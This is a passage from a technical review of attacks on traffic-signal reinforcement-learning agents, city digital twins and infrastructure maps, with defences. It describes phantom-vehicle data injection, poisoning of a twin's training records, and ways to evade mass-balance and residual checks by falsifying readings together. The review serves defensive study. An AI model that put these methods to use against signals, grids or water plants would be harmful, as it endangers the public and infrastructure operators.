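The phantom cars never drive away, so road A still scores 0.25 at the next decision. Road B has reached 0.40 by then and gets its turn ten seconds late. With 20 phantom cars, it has to wait 30 seconds. (The table assumes that no more real cars arrive on road A and that a tie leaves the lights as they are.)

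| Time | Road B's score while it waits | Road A with 10 phantom cars | Road A with 20 phantom cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10 s | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 30 s | 0.60 | – | 0.50 |

After 30 seconds, road B has 14 cars queuing and the driver at the front has waited 50 seconds. Road B gets the green only because its queue and wait have grown enough to outweigh the phantom cars. An attacker who also exaggerated the waiting time on road A could keep road A green for longer.

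### Why a signed report can still be false

A connected vehicle regularly broadcasts its position and speed by radio. The US system is designed to attach a digital signature to each message. The signature proves which device sent the message, but not that the reported position is true. A message alone can report a car that doesn't exist, whereas a detector in the road has to sense an actual vehicle. The false report also upsets no physical balance that would expose it.

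In 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. I-SIG uses a conventional optimiser, not RL, and had cut delay by 26.6 per cent in tests at real intersections in Arizona and California. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1 per cent, which left traffic 23.4 per cent worse off than without I-SIG.

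Roadside computers were too slow to plan far ahead, which was part of the problem. The software tried to serve every known vehicle within a short plan, so one car that claimed it would arrive late could lengthen a green light for everyone.

The other weakness was in how I-SIG estimated the number of cars without radios. It based the estimate on the furthest connected car that had stopped, so one false position far back could add a whole queue of cars that did not exist. When half the vehicles were connected and the software planned further ahead, this attack nearly tripled total delay. The problem could last a long time, because the department estimated that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of vehicles to have the equipment, even if it became compulsory in new cars.

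### Four intersections in Minnesota

In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) tested RL agents on a simulation of four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's peak and off-peak traffic data. Each agent observed how many vehicles were arriving and leaving, chose the next signal phase, and earned a reward when total waiting time fell. They compared the agents with fixed timing set by Webster's method, a standard formula that calculates green times from expected traffic.

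The researchers falsified the data by adding phantom vehicles to the count for a randomly chosen phase. They tested five levels of attack, with the typical number of phantom vehicles ranging from one to five. They ran each level ten times, along with ten runs on unaltered data, and counted the stopped vehicles over 45 minutes.

When no vehicle reports were falsified, reinforcement learning left fewer vehicles stopped than fixed timing did. Its performance worsened as falsification increased, while fixed timing was unaffected because it doesn't use live vehicle counts. At peak hours, traffic exceeded the intersections' capacity, so queues became unstable under both methods, but the pattern was otherwise the same.

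This attack needed no knowledge of the agent. Stern and Kiani only added vehicles, so the false counts could not cancel out as the random errors in the grid experiments could. The agents may also have been more sensitive because they trained for only 2,000 steps (ten episodes of 200), compared with 100,000 for the Cologne agent.

### The Cologne intersection

Saleh and colleagues considered a more limited attacker, who could add phantom cars to the queues reported for one of the four roads but could not remove real cars or change the reports from the other roads. The attacker could add at most 10 or 20 phantom cars to each of that road's two lanes.

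They compared several ways of choosing the false numbers. The simplest was to report the largest allowed queue every time. In a more sophisticated attack, they trained a model to imitate the agent's choice of phases and, as in the home-battery experiment, used it to compute the false reports. The table gives the average wait in seconds.

| Method | Up to 10 phantom cars a lane | Up to 20 phantom cars a lane |
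|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Imitation trained on one road's data | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitation trained on all four roads' data | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Largest queue allowed | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The imitation trained on one road predicted the agent's choices correctly only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the one trained on all four. But attacks using either one did similar damage, and neither did more than the simplest method. Under the ten-car limit, even an attacker with a complete copy of the agent raised the wait only to 17.0 seconds.

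Saleh and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the reporting channel rather than the attacker's skill. This makes sense for an attacker who can only add cars, because the numbers can only be pushed in one direction and there is no need to calculate it. An attacker on a power grid may be able to move hundreds of readings up or down, and finding a harmful combination takes much more work. When the researchers lifted the restrictions and let an attacker with a copy of the traffic-signal agent change every reading in either direction, the average wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

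Random inflation probably did less damage because it added fewer phantom cars on average. With the limit doubled to 20, it caused a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds caused by always reporting ten extra cars.

Nearly all the delay was on the other roads. Under the one-road imitation attack with ten phantom cars, the average wait on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The attacker's road also received more of the green time, up from 46 to 66 per cent. A driver could therefore use the same attack to get through faster or to cause a jam.

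The agent in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. When the researchers repeated the one-road imitation attack on five newly trained agents, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The study assumes that the attacker controls the total reported for a road or can pose as several vehicles, since one properly identified car can't appear as ten. No attack had to get past a detector. Always reporting the largest possible queue is crude and may be easy to spot, so an attacker's skill could matter more once a city checks its reports.

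### How attacked agents compare with fixed timing

Fixed-time signals are immune to false live reports, but they can still be attacked. Engineers base fixed plans on measured traffic, and *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studied what happens when an attacker falsifies those measurements. Someone who gets into the controller can also change its settings directly. Stern therefore goes too far in calling these signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article by CCAT, the research centre that funded the Minnesota study.

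Fixed timing is immune to false reports, but its average wait in Cologne was 38.9 seconds, longer than the RL agent's under every attack in the table. Only the unrestricted attacker, which is not in the table, made the RL agent worse than fixed timing.

Results from two Chinese cities were less favourable to RL. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, attacked two RL controllers using three sets of traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou, with four kinds of false readings at two strengths. The average journey took longer than under fixed timing in 35 of the 48 combinations, including all 16 with the Hangzhou data. In Hangzhou, the average journey took 407 seconds under fixed timing and between 425 and 568 seconds under the attacked controllers. These attackers could raise or lower readings throughout the network, which partly explains the difference from Cologne.

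An agent that cuts waits from 38.9 to 5.3 seconds has either learned a great deal or been compared with a poor fixed plan. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, point out that many studies compare RL only with fixed timing, although actuated signals are now the usual practice. Compared with well-tuned actuated signals at a simulated intersection, their agent reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement.

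If the Cologne agent had a similar advantage over actuated signals, the average wait under those signals would be roughly 6 to 8 seconds. An attack that raised the agent's average wait to 17 seconds would then make it more than twice as long as under the actuated signals, which a city would probably be replacing. This is only an illustration, since the two studies use different intersections and measures, but it suggests that the comparison with fixed timing makes the attacked agent look better than it should.

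### Delay and danger

False reports can cause long queues, but they do not normally give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. The Cologne agent can choose only from phases without conflicts. Kwesiga and colleagues' agent also chooses from compatible pairs of movements, and software blocks any choice that would break the minimum green, yellow or all-red times.

The signal controller enforces its own limits. Chen and colleagues note that hardware enforces the minimum and maximum green times in I-SIG. When Li and colleagues connected their system to real roadside equipment, the commercial controller still controlled phases and timing.

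The last protection is a separate conflict monitor, like the ones in Chattanooga's roadside cabinets. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council, explains that every intersection has one. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies that when the monitor detects a malfunction, the signals should flash red in every direction. Drivers treat this as a stop sign, so the intersection is safer but much slower.

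| Possible result of a false report | What prevents or limits it |
|---|---|
| Green for two conflicting movements | The agent's list of phases, the controller and the conflict monitor |
| A change of lights without enough yellow or all-red time | The controller's timing rules |
| A green that is too short or lasts indefinitely | The controller's minimum and maximum green times |
| A legal green for an empty road while others queue | No conflict protection, because nothing is in conflict |

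However, the controller's software is not always reliable. In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) examined three controllers with publicly available code, two of which have been through field trials, and found 17 security-relevant faults. Some produced conflicting greens, while others left too little time between movements or shortened the time for pedestrians. Seven of the 17 arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a breakdown. In one case, ordinary detector requests started a green too soon, so a false request could presumably do the same.

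Gao and Liu tested the software without the conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet. The monitor should catch two conflicting green lights, but one that checks only for conflicts would not detect that a pedestrian had too little time to cross.

Delay can also be dangerous. In the 2018 simulations, queues of left-turning cars spilled out of their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight, which could hold up an ambulance. Stern and Kiani warn that frustrated drivers may cause accidents, but they measured only stopped vehicles.

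### Checking reports against the road

The most direct defence is to compare the reports with readings from sensors that the city controls. Detectors under the stop line are already common. In the two-road example, road A reports 12 cars but only two cross during ten seconds of green, so a detector would reveal the mismatch after one phase. An actuated signal could also end the green early because no more cars were coming. The attacker would still gain a few seconds each time, and each extra change of lights would add three seconds of yellow.

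Cameras can spot a falsely reported car before it affects the lights, but only at short range. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues put the useful range of a traffic camera at about 100 metres, while vehicle radios reach more than 300. Their detector starts with the cars the camera can see and works outwards, using a model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the next cars should be. It flags reports that don't fit, then reruns the signal plan without each suspect car to see whether the estimated delay falls.

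The detector caught at least 95 per cent of the falsified traffic snapshots from the two Michigan attacks, with false alarms on 7 per cent of genuine ones. It made no mistakes when every car was connected. When only a quarter of cars were connected, lowering the false alarm rate to 1 per cent reduced the share of attacks caught to about 70 per cent.

In those simulations the controller made a new plan every 30 to 60 seconds, so a 7 per cent rate would produce about four to nine false alarms an hour at one intersection, too many for staff to investigate each one. But the congestion took about 18 minutes to build, so a city could wait for several alarms before acting. Shen and colleagues tested I-SIG, which calculates total delay as part of its planning. An RL agent would need another way to estimate how much a suspect car mattered.

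### Limits on plausible queues

Saleh and colleagues suggest rejecting queues that grow faster than traffic can arrive. If at most one car can enter a lane every two seconds, the lane's queue can't grow by more than five cars in ten seconds, so a sudden jump of ten cars would fail the check. An attacker who added two phantom cars every ten seconds would pass it and reach ten phantom cars in 50 seconds, so the limit slows the attack but doesn't stop it. A cap on the total queue, based on the length of the lane, would limit the damage further.

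Stern proposes that neighbouring intersections share their counts, so that a queue at one can be checked against the number of cars that left the last. The Minnesota simulations did not test this. Counts may also disagree without any false reports, as they did by up to 20 per cent at a few intersections in Chattanooga, so the check would have to allow some mismatch, and an attacker could keep false reports within that margin.

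Li and colleagues' method tries to repair suspect data before the agent uses it. They train a model on traffic from several cities to turn corrupted readings into plausible ones. With this repair, the RL controllers beat fixed timing in all 48 combinations described above, although in one Hangzhou case the margin was only four seconds. The method relies on a separate detector to identify suspect data, but in these tests the researchers applied the repair directly to the attacked data. A real detector would miss some attacks. It might also flag genuine traffic leaving a football match, and the repair could then remove part of a real queue from the data.

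### When to fall back

A city that no longer trusts its vehicle reports can switch to fixed timing, but this doesn't always help. In Cologne, switching during the ten-car attack would have raised the average wait from about 17 seconds to 38.9. With the Hangzhou data, it would have shortened journeys under every attack. A city should therefore compare its own fixed plan with an agent under attack before deciding when to switch.

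If false alarms kept the Cologne intersection on fixed timing 7 per cent of the time, the average wait would rise from 5.3 to about 7.7 seconds. An attacker might also trigger the switch to fixed timing on purpose.

Actuated control is probably a better fallback where the road has detectors. It ignores the vehicle reports but still responds to real traffic, so the city would lose much less each time it switched to it. The city would have to keep maintaining the detectors, though, even after the agent no longer depended on them.

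## Who may see a city's twin: Singapore and the United Kingdom

Unlike sending false vehicle reports to a signal controller, copying a city's twin leaves the readings and traffic lights unchanged and sets off no alarm. But the thief learns where the cables run and perhaps which ones the city most needs. Governments also release some of this information on purpose, because planners, builders and researchers need it. Singapore has opened a 3D version of its national map to the public, while the United Kingdom lets only invited users see its map of underground pipes and cables.

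### Why a combined map can be sensitive

Suppose a hospital has two electricity cables so that it can stay open if one fails. One record shows the first cable running under a street, another shows the second cable under the same street, and a telecoms company's map puts the hospital's data line there too. Each record is unremarkable on its own, but together they show that one careless digger could cut all three lines. Both the hospital's managers and a saboteur would want to know this.

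A dataset that is safe to publish alone can still expose more than expected once somebody combines it with others. Ofgem (2026), Britain's energy regulator, calls this aggregation risk in *Securing Open Data in Energy*. Checking for it is hard because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of datasets. A hundred datasets make 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups. A new release can also make an old one sensitive, and a publisher can't recall files already downloaded. Ofgem adds that machine learning and cheaper computing have made it easier to combine data, which increases both the benefits and the risk.

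Surveyors can also collect more data than they intend to. CICES, the UK's institution for civil engineering surveyors, warns in *Secure Data Management for Utility Surveys* (2026) that methods such as laser scanning may capture whiteboards and name plaques inside nearby offices. It also warns clients that an unusually low quote may mean the surveyor plans to sell the surplus data.

### Singapore's national map

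The Singapore Land Authority, the government's mapping agency, surveyed the whole country from the air in 2014 and from the streets in 2015. GIM International's *Singapore’s journey towards a nationwide digital twin* describes the resulting 3D map as the foundation of the country's digital twin. In 2019 the authority began a second survey to record changes, again covering every public road, according to EDACafe's *Singapore Land Authority Uses 3D Reality Modeling*. A map that depends on surveys several years apart is a digital model by the data-flow test. However, OneMap, the authority's online map, has included live traffic data since 2017.

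The public version is called OneMap3D. The authority let businesses, developers and the public try it in September 2020 (*Launch of OneMap3D Beta at Singapore Geospatial Week+ 2020*) and officially launched it a year later (*SLA launches OneMap3D, and signs MOUs with Ninja Van, Kabam and PropNex*).

It is unclear how much this version differs from the one that government agencies use. A limited search found no official list of what the authority withholds or why. The term "open-source" doesn't clarify the difference, because the authority uses it for the public portal, while EDACafe uses it for a map shared among government agencies, authorities and consultants. Some uses that the Singapore Land Authority lists in a slide presentation, such as border control and underground mapping, probably need data that it would not want to publish, but this is a guess.

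The same list includes urban planning, research on urban heat and estimates of how much solar power the city could generate. GovInsider's *How Singapore plans to simulate public services in 3D* describes another use, in which drones carry defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest.

Singapore began developing a separate twin of its power grid in 2021. The Energy Market Authority's *Leveraging digital solutions to future proof Singapore energy grid* describes it as two models, one of the equipment and one of the network. A thief would probably learn more about the effects of a power failure from this twin than from a 3D map of the city.

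### The United Kingdom's map of pipes and cables

The National Underground Asset Register (NUAR) is a digital map of buried pipes and cables in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has a similar system called Vault. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which oversees NUAR, reports in *National Underground Asset Register tranche 1* (2025) that the UK has around 4 million kilometres of underground pipes and cables, and that people digging accidentally hit them an estimated 60,000 times a year. This costs the economy £2.4 billion, an average of £40,000 per strike. Without NUAR, they have to collect records from six to ten organisations before digging, which takes 6.1 days on average. NUAR's operators want to cut that to 60 seconds.

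The proposed rules would require a record of each pipe or cable's type, location, owner and contact details. Owners could choose to add its voltage or pressure, material, size and depth.

By September 2026 the map covered 3.2 million kilometres of pipes and cables, 80 per cent of the known total, with data from 400 owners (The Construction Index, *NUAR marks first year with OS*, 2026). GDS expects more than 600 owners to contribute eventually. All the major gas, electricity and water companies already do (*National Underground Asset Register (NUAR)*), but by March 2026 only 62 per cent of local authorities had shared their data (Highways Magazine, *NUAR reaches 90 roads authorities*). Pipes or cables may therefore lie under areas that look empty on the map.

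NUAR is closer to a shared model than to a twin with live control. Asset owners update the map by uploading new versions of their records. No sensor updates it, and nobody can use it to close a valve. The proposed rules would require owners to upload updates at least every 28 days for anything that could injure or kill someone if struck, and at least every three months for everything else.

The New Roads and Street Works Act 1991 required owners in England and Wales to record their pipes and cables and share the information, but did not specify how or when. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires the government to keep the register and lets ministers require owners, by regulation, to upload their data. GDS did not expect to enforce the first uploads before spring 2027, so the map has grown mainly through voluntary contributions.

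### Who can open the map

Only owners that have contributed data, and contractors working for them, may use NUAR. Access was still by invitation in August 2026, according to Geovation's *NUAR explained*. Users may consult the map to plan a safe excavation. They may not use it to choose a site for a car charger or decide where to extend a broadband network, although the data would help with both.

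A user can request data only for places where their organisation works, and only for a limited area at a time, such as a square with sides of 100 or 500 metres. Some users can view only what a colleague has requested, and some administrators can manage accounts but cannot see any pipe data. The system logs all activity, and NUAR offers owners reports on who has looked at their data and when.

These limits make bulk copying slow and conspicuous. Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, so copying its map in 500-metre squares would take nearly 6,300 requests. The limits protect a single site less, because copying its map might take only one request. They also don't stop someone who breaks into the underlying database, which NUAR protects with measures such as encryption and separated networks.

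Owners can hide the details of a sensitive pipe or cable. Users then see a marked zone with an instruction to contact the owner. This protects the person digging, but anyone looking at the map can also see that the zone contains something worth hiding. Leaving the area blank would avoid that problem, but somebody might then drill into a live cable.

GDS proposed to consider full exemptions only on national security grounds. These could cover apparatus inside certain protected sites, including "prohibited places" under the National Security Act 2023, such as defence sites. Ministers could also grant an exemption where they reasonably considered it necessary to protect the country's safety and interests. If GDS later makes more details compulsory, it may record pipe diameters in broad bands rather than exactly.

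### How much to publish

The main arguments for wider access are economic benefit and safety. GDS expects NUAR to add at least £400 million a year to the economy, and the official impact assessment, the Geospatial Commission's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), estimates the total net benefit at about £4.6 billion. The law firm Travers Smith argues in *The new National Underground Asset Register* that overly tight restrictions on access could put the £400 million a year at risk.

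However, the government's forecasts suggest that most of that benefit does not depend on opening the map to more people. Duffield (2025), in *Unlocking NUAR's full potential*, estimates that letting landowners, developers and the public use it for safe digging would add as much as £28 million a year. That is 7 per cent of £400 million, or the cost of about 700 strikes. The estimate seems to exclude most of the 100-plus other uses Duffield's team identified, including flood planning and house purchases, so wider access could be worth more.

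Asset owners told the team they strongly supported wider access with suitable safeguards, and the government's security advisers supported it in principle. Deciding how much detail each group needs is harder. Duffield suggests some people outside the industry might get a low-detail map and a limited number of searches. A company looking for a building site might see only how crowded the ground is, summarised over a grid of hexagons. Researchers might work with detailed data inside a secure environment.

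In *Towards a comprehensive National Underground Asset Register, integrated into the existing ecosystem* (2026), GDS proposes to have the rules for wider access fully in place by April 2028. Meanwhile, prospective users can try their ideas in a NUAR test environment, which GDS planned to fill with synthetic data.

Secrecy also makes the system harder for outsiders to check. Under GDS's own standard, government services should publish new source code, but *Open sourcing elements of NUAR* (2025) explains that the team publishes only selected parts of the project because of the security risk. This may be sensible for such a map, but it prevents independent programmers from looking for faults in the unpublished code.

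Ofgem, by contrast, requires energy companies to treat their data as "presumed open", which means they must publish it unless a review finds a risk that they can't reduce enough. The rule has applied to electricity transmission and gas networks since 2021, and to local electricity networks since 2023. It follows the government's general policy, which CPNI's *Security-Minded approach to Open and Shared Data* (2020) describes as a presumption to publish unless there are clear reasons not to, such as privacy or national security. Developers and local authorities have used the energy data for local energy plans, national maps of power cuts, and power cut alerts for drivers of electric cars.

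Ofgem has since become more cautious. In January 2026 an attack in Berlin left 40,000 households without power for more than four days, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said afterwards that authorities should review how much they disclose about key infrastructure. Ofgem cites this attack among its reasons for changing the review process, but judges that withdrawing the data altogether would do more harm than good. It expects companies to publish somewhat less and share more with known partners.

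In May 2026 Ofgem proposed three ways of deciding what to publish and scored each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on five criteria:

| Criterion | A central body decides | Companies decide, then a central body checks | Companies decide, with better guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Data security | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Data quality | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of change | 1 | 3 | 4 |
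| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

Ofgem favoured letting companies decide, with a central check, but that result depends on giving all five criteria equal weight. If security counted double, this option would tie with full central control at 19 points.

The security score is also narrow, because Ofgem defines it by how likely the system is to publish sensitive data by mistake. A central body that saw every dataset would be well placed to spot dangerous combinations, but companies would have to send it everything, including data unfit for publication. NIST has warned about gathering a system's measurements in one place. With only a central check, companies would keep data they judge too sensitive to publish on their own computers. The scores therefore probably understate the risk of theft under full central control.

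### What a thief could do with a copy

A stolen copy of NUAR would show where a cable runs but little about what happens when it fails. The map holds no power flows, and owners may not have recorded the voltage. A grid twin contains the network and the means to calculate its flows. An intruder with a copy could run the same contingency analysis as the operator and learn which failures the grid would survive and which would overload other lines. Running the analysis on the copy would not touch the real grid or set off an alarm. The copy would also supply most of the grid model needed to create false readings that pass the residual check. A complete copy would be more useful to an attacker than a partial one, since in Chu and colleagues' simulations the attacker who modelled the operator's whole chain of software did better than the one who assumed a simple dispatch program.

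A limited search found no documented theft of a grid's or city's twin. Kismul, Al-Khateeb and Jahankhani (2023), in *A critical review of digital twin confidentiality in a smart city*, list the risk that a thief could use stolen data to reproduce a twin for further attacks, but they take it from a consulting firm's list of risks rather than an incident. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because the original still works after a file is copied, and its owner might learn of the theft only from the access logs or not at all.

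Some parts of a stolen twin lose their value much faster than others. A copy of the live data is soon out of date because breaker positions and loads can change within minutes. Cables can stay in place for decades. If 2 per cent of a network's routes change each year, a copy of the map is still about 90 per cent correct after five years. A company can't change these routes as quickly as a stolen password, because moving a cable means digging up the street. CICES therefore advises surveyors who are allowed to keep a copy of their data to destroy it securely once the contract and warranty periods end.

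An out-of-date map causes problems for honest users sooner than for a saboteur, who needs only one important cable that is still where the map shows it. Contractors need to know about every pipe near where they dig, including one laid last week that may not be on the map yet.

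## Digital twins that approve actions, and what happens when they are corrupted

An intruder who corrupts a digital twin can do more harm than one who steals a copy and leaves the original working, especially if the twin is used to decide which actions are safe enough to carry out. A twin in this role simulates each proposed action and allows it only if the predicted state stays within set limits. The result depends on the twin's model and data, so an attacker who controls either one may get a dangerous action approved.

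### Simulating a command before it takes effect

*FOGNITE* (2025) proposes using digital twins to check decisions about how to divide computing work among the computers that would help run a smart grid. Reinforcement learning agents make these decisions. Small local twins estimate the effect on delays, temperature and power use, while larger twins in the cloud use past data and forecasts to estimate the effect on the whole grid. The system carries out a decision only if the twins confirm that it meets the performance and safety thresholds.

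*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to check commands that open circuit breakers. An intruder can send these commands in the correct format, so ordinary network security software is unlikely to flag them. Contingency analysis offers little protection because it mostly tests the loss of one component at a time, and the intruder can open several lines at once. In the paper's simulations, opening three lines overloaded another.

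Lin and colleagues' software reads each command on the control network, works out which breakers it would open and calculates the resulting power flows. A full calculation repeats until its answer settles, which can take too long, while the fast linear approximation can be wrong by as much as 35 per cent. The software therefore starts the full calculation from the latest known state and limits the number of repetitions. The limit is the average number it would need to analyse each affected device separately.

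On a model of a real grid with 2,736 buses, the check took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78 per cent false positives and 0.01 per cent false negatives. At 500 legitimate commands a day, that false-positive rate would produce about four false alarms. The software doesn't block commands itself. A separate response uses the relays' existing ability to reclose a line soon after it opens.

### Why a shared data feed defeats the check

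Suppose a line with a limit of 400 megawatts is carrying 390, but falsified readings show 330. An agent proposes a cheaper pattern of generation that would add 50 megawatts to the line. The twin predicts a load of 380 and approves the change, but the line ends up carrying 440.

The agent and the twin both calculated correctly. A second twin with the same data feed would also have approved the change, and an operator looking at the same readings might have too. A trustworthy meter on that one line would have raised the prediction to 440 and stopped the change.

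The simulated Texas grid had this weakness, because its dispatch program and its contingency analysis both used loads calculated from the same false readings.

In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used false readings to target the 25 lines and transformers closest to their limits after an outage, and could overload only eight. Most of the overloads were under 10 per cent, which gives operators some time to act before the line overheats and trips. One attack required control of the readings at more than 800 of the 2,000 buses. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, had found that false readings could overload lines without a further outage, but their simulated dispatch kept no N-1 margin.

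### BALLAST and its water plant

In the Texas simulation, the attacker falsified the readings but did not alter the model. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) also tested attacks on the records a twin learns from, using a simulation of SWaT, a six-stage water-treatment testbed.

BALLAST's twin approves changes to the plant's computer network, not commands to valves or pumps. The system regularly changes the network addresses of the plant's controllers so an intruder's map of them goes out of date. A badly timed change can lose a command and leave a valve in the wrong position for half a second. An RL agent therefore chooses how often to change the addresses, and the twin must approve each change.

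The twin is a neural network trained on five days of normal operation. It uses the last 50 seconds of data to forecast the next 10. The water in two tanks must stay between fixed levels, and the pH at one stage between 6.75 and 7.25. In the first tank, the allowed range is 500 to 800 millimetres. The software narrows this range at each end by 30 millimetres for any disturbance an address change may cause and by about 11 for forecast error, so it approves the change only if the forecast water level is between about 541 and 759 millimetres.

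With the twin's veto, the plant never left its safe range in 50 simulated half-hour runs. Without it, the plant left that range eight times. However, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler rule might work as well. An address change disturbs the network for milliseconds, while the water level changes over minutes, so it may be enough to check that the plant is currently near its normal state.

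### Telling a false reading from a wrong twin

BALLAST periodically retrains its twin on stored records. An attacker who falsifies some of them (poisoning) can teach the twin to expect false readings, and the twin will then agree with those readings when they arrive. To catch this, BALLAST has a separate monitor that learns nothing from the records. It compares the change in a tank's volume $V$ with the water that should be flowing in and out:

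$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}}\right|$$

An open inlet valve should add 2.5 cubic metres an hour and a running pump should remove 1.8, so the tank should gain 0.7 when both are on. If the level sensor shows no change, $r$ is 0.7, above the monitor's threshold of 0.35. BALLAST combines this result with a comparison of the twin and the sensors, which count as disagreeing if they differ by more than 5 per cent of the safe range.

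| Twin and sensors | Mass balance | BALLAST's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Holds | Normal |
| Agree | Fails | The readings are false and the twin has learned to accept them |
| Suddenly disagree | Holds | The twin is wrong |
| Slowly drift apart | Holds | The equipment is wearing or the twin is out of date |
| Disagree | Fails | No rule applies |

The last row shows a gap in BALLAST's poisoning rules. A crude false reading could conflict with a healthy twin and also break the mass balance, but neither rule, as written, would raise an alarm.

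In the poisoning test, the attacker could alter up to 10 per cent of the records used for retraining. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved an action that took the plant outside its safe range. Attacks succeeded in 78.5 per cent of trials without the defence and 12.1 per cent with it. These figures are puzzling because the study reports 100 trials for each kind of attack, and 100 yes-or-no results can only give whole percentages.

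The defence doesn't cover an attacker who knows the mass-balance equation and falsifies the sensor readings and command records together. In the example, the attacker could hold the level reading steady and alter the records to show the valve closed and the pump off. The monitor would then calculate $0 - 0 + 0$ and find nothing wrong. The attacker would also have to falsify the readings from a flow meter used as a cross-check. Matched false readings pass a grid's residual test for the same reason.

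Wear could also cause false alarms. If the pump lost 20 per cent of its capacity, it would remove only 1.44 cubic metres an hour, and the shortfall of 0.36 cubic metres an hour would exceed the threshold. A twin retrained on recent data would agree with the sensors, so BALLAST would wrongly report that the readings had been falsified. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested an out-of-date twin but did not test the monitor on worn equipment.

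### Disagreement over time as a warning sign

Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, look for attacks in the way a twin and its plant drift apart. Their twin is also a neural network trained only on normal operation. It forecasts readings up to ten steps ahead, and the software gives the forecast errors a score $z_t$ for how unusual they are. It then keeps a running total:

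$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - 0.05)$$

A matching total tracks unusually low scores. An alarm starts when either total moves more than 3 from zero, so several moderately unusual scores in a row can trigger it, just as one extreme score can. The alarm lasts 10 steps, and the software then blocks new alarms for 50 steps.

The researchers tested the method on recorded attacks from SWaT, on HAI (a dataset from another industrial control system), and on BATADAL (a dataset from a simulated water-distribution network). They also degraded the twin by delaying its input by ten steps and leaving out some readings, but the detector still compared the twin's forecasts with up-to-date readings.

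| Dataset | Twin's input | Attacks detected | Average delay (steps) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Normal | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Degraded | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% |
| HAI | Normal | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% |
| HAI | Degraded | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | Normal | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Degraded | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% |

The false alarm rates count only the steps at which a new alarm starts, which makes them look low. Since an alarm and the pause after it together last 60 steps, the rate can't go much above 1 in 60, or 1.67 per cent. With a degraded twin, the detector's rate was at or near that limit on all three datasets. If each step is one of SWaT's one-second readings, that is about one false alarm a minute.

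A detector that sounds this often finds many attacks by chance. An alarm that came on for 10 steps in every 60, whatever the plant was doing, would catch every attack longer than 50 steps, after an average wait of about 21 steps. The delays on SWaT were similar, at 22 and 26 steps, so those perfect scores may mean very little.

The result on HAI with normal input is much better evidence. False alarms started only about once in 208 steps, and the detector caught 48 of 50 attacks after an average of 28 steps. On BATADAL, degrading the twin raised the number of attacks detected from two to four. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that the degradation made the attacks easier to detect, but the improvement may come from having three times as many alarms.

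Their method assumes that the attacker can't alter the twin's model. They leave out an attacker who compromises both the plant and the twin.

*Distributed Snitch Digital Twin-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses disagreement between digital twins and real controllers to detect attacks on wind generators. Each generator has a twin of its power-electronics controller, which calculates how the controller would behave if nobody had attacked it. The twins also work together, so a generator with a falsified reactive-power setting should stand out from the others. An attacker who changed every generator in the same way might be harder to spot.

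### Poisoned records that produce an unstable controller

Some engineers design controllers from recorded data without first building a model of the system. They apply a series of inputs, record how the system responds and calculate a control rule that should bring it back to its target. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who alters those records can make every controller designed this way unstable.

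A system with one variable shows how. Let $x_k$ be its distance from the target at step $k$, and $u_k$ the control input:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k, \qquad u_k = K x_k$$

With the controller running, each step multiplies $x$ by $a + bK$. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the true values are $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, so the distance halves at each step even without control.

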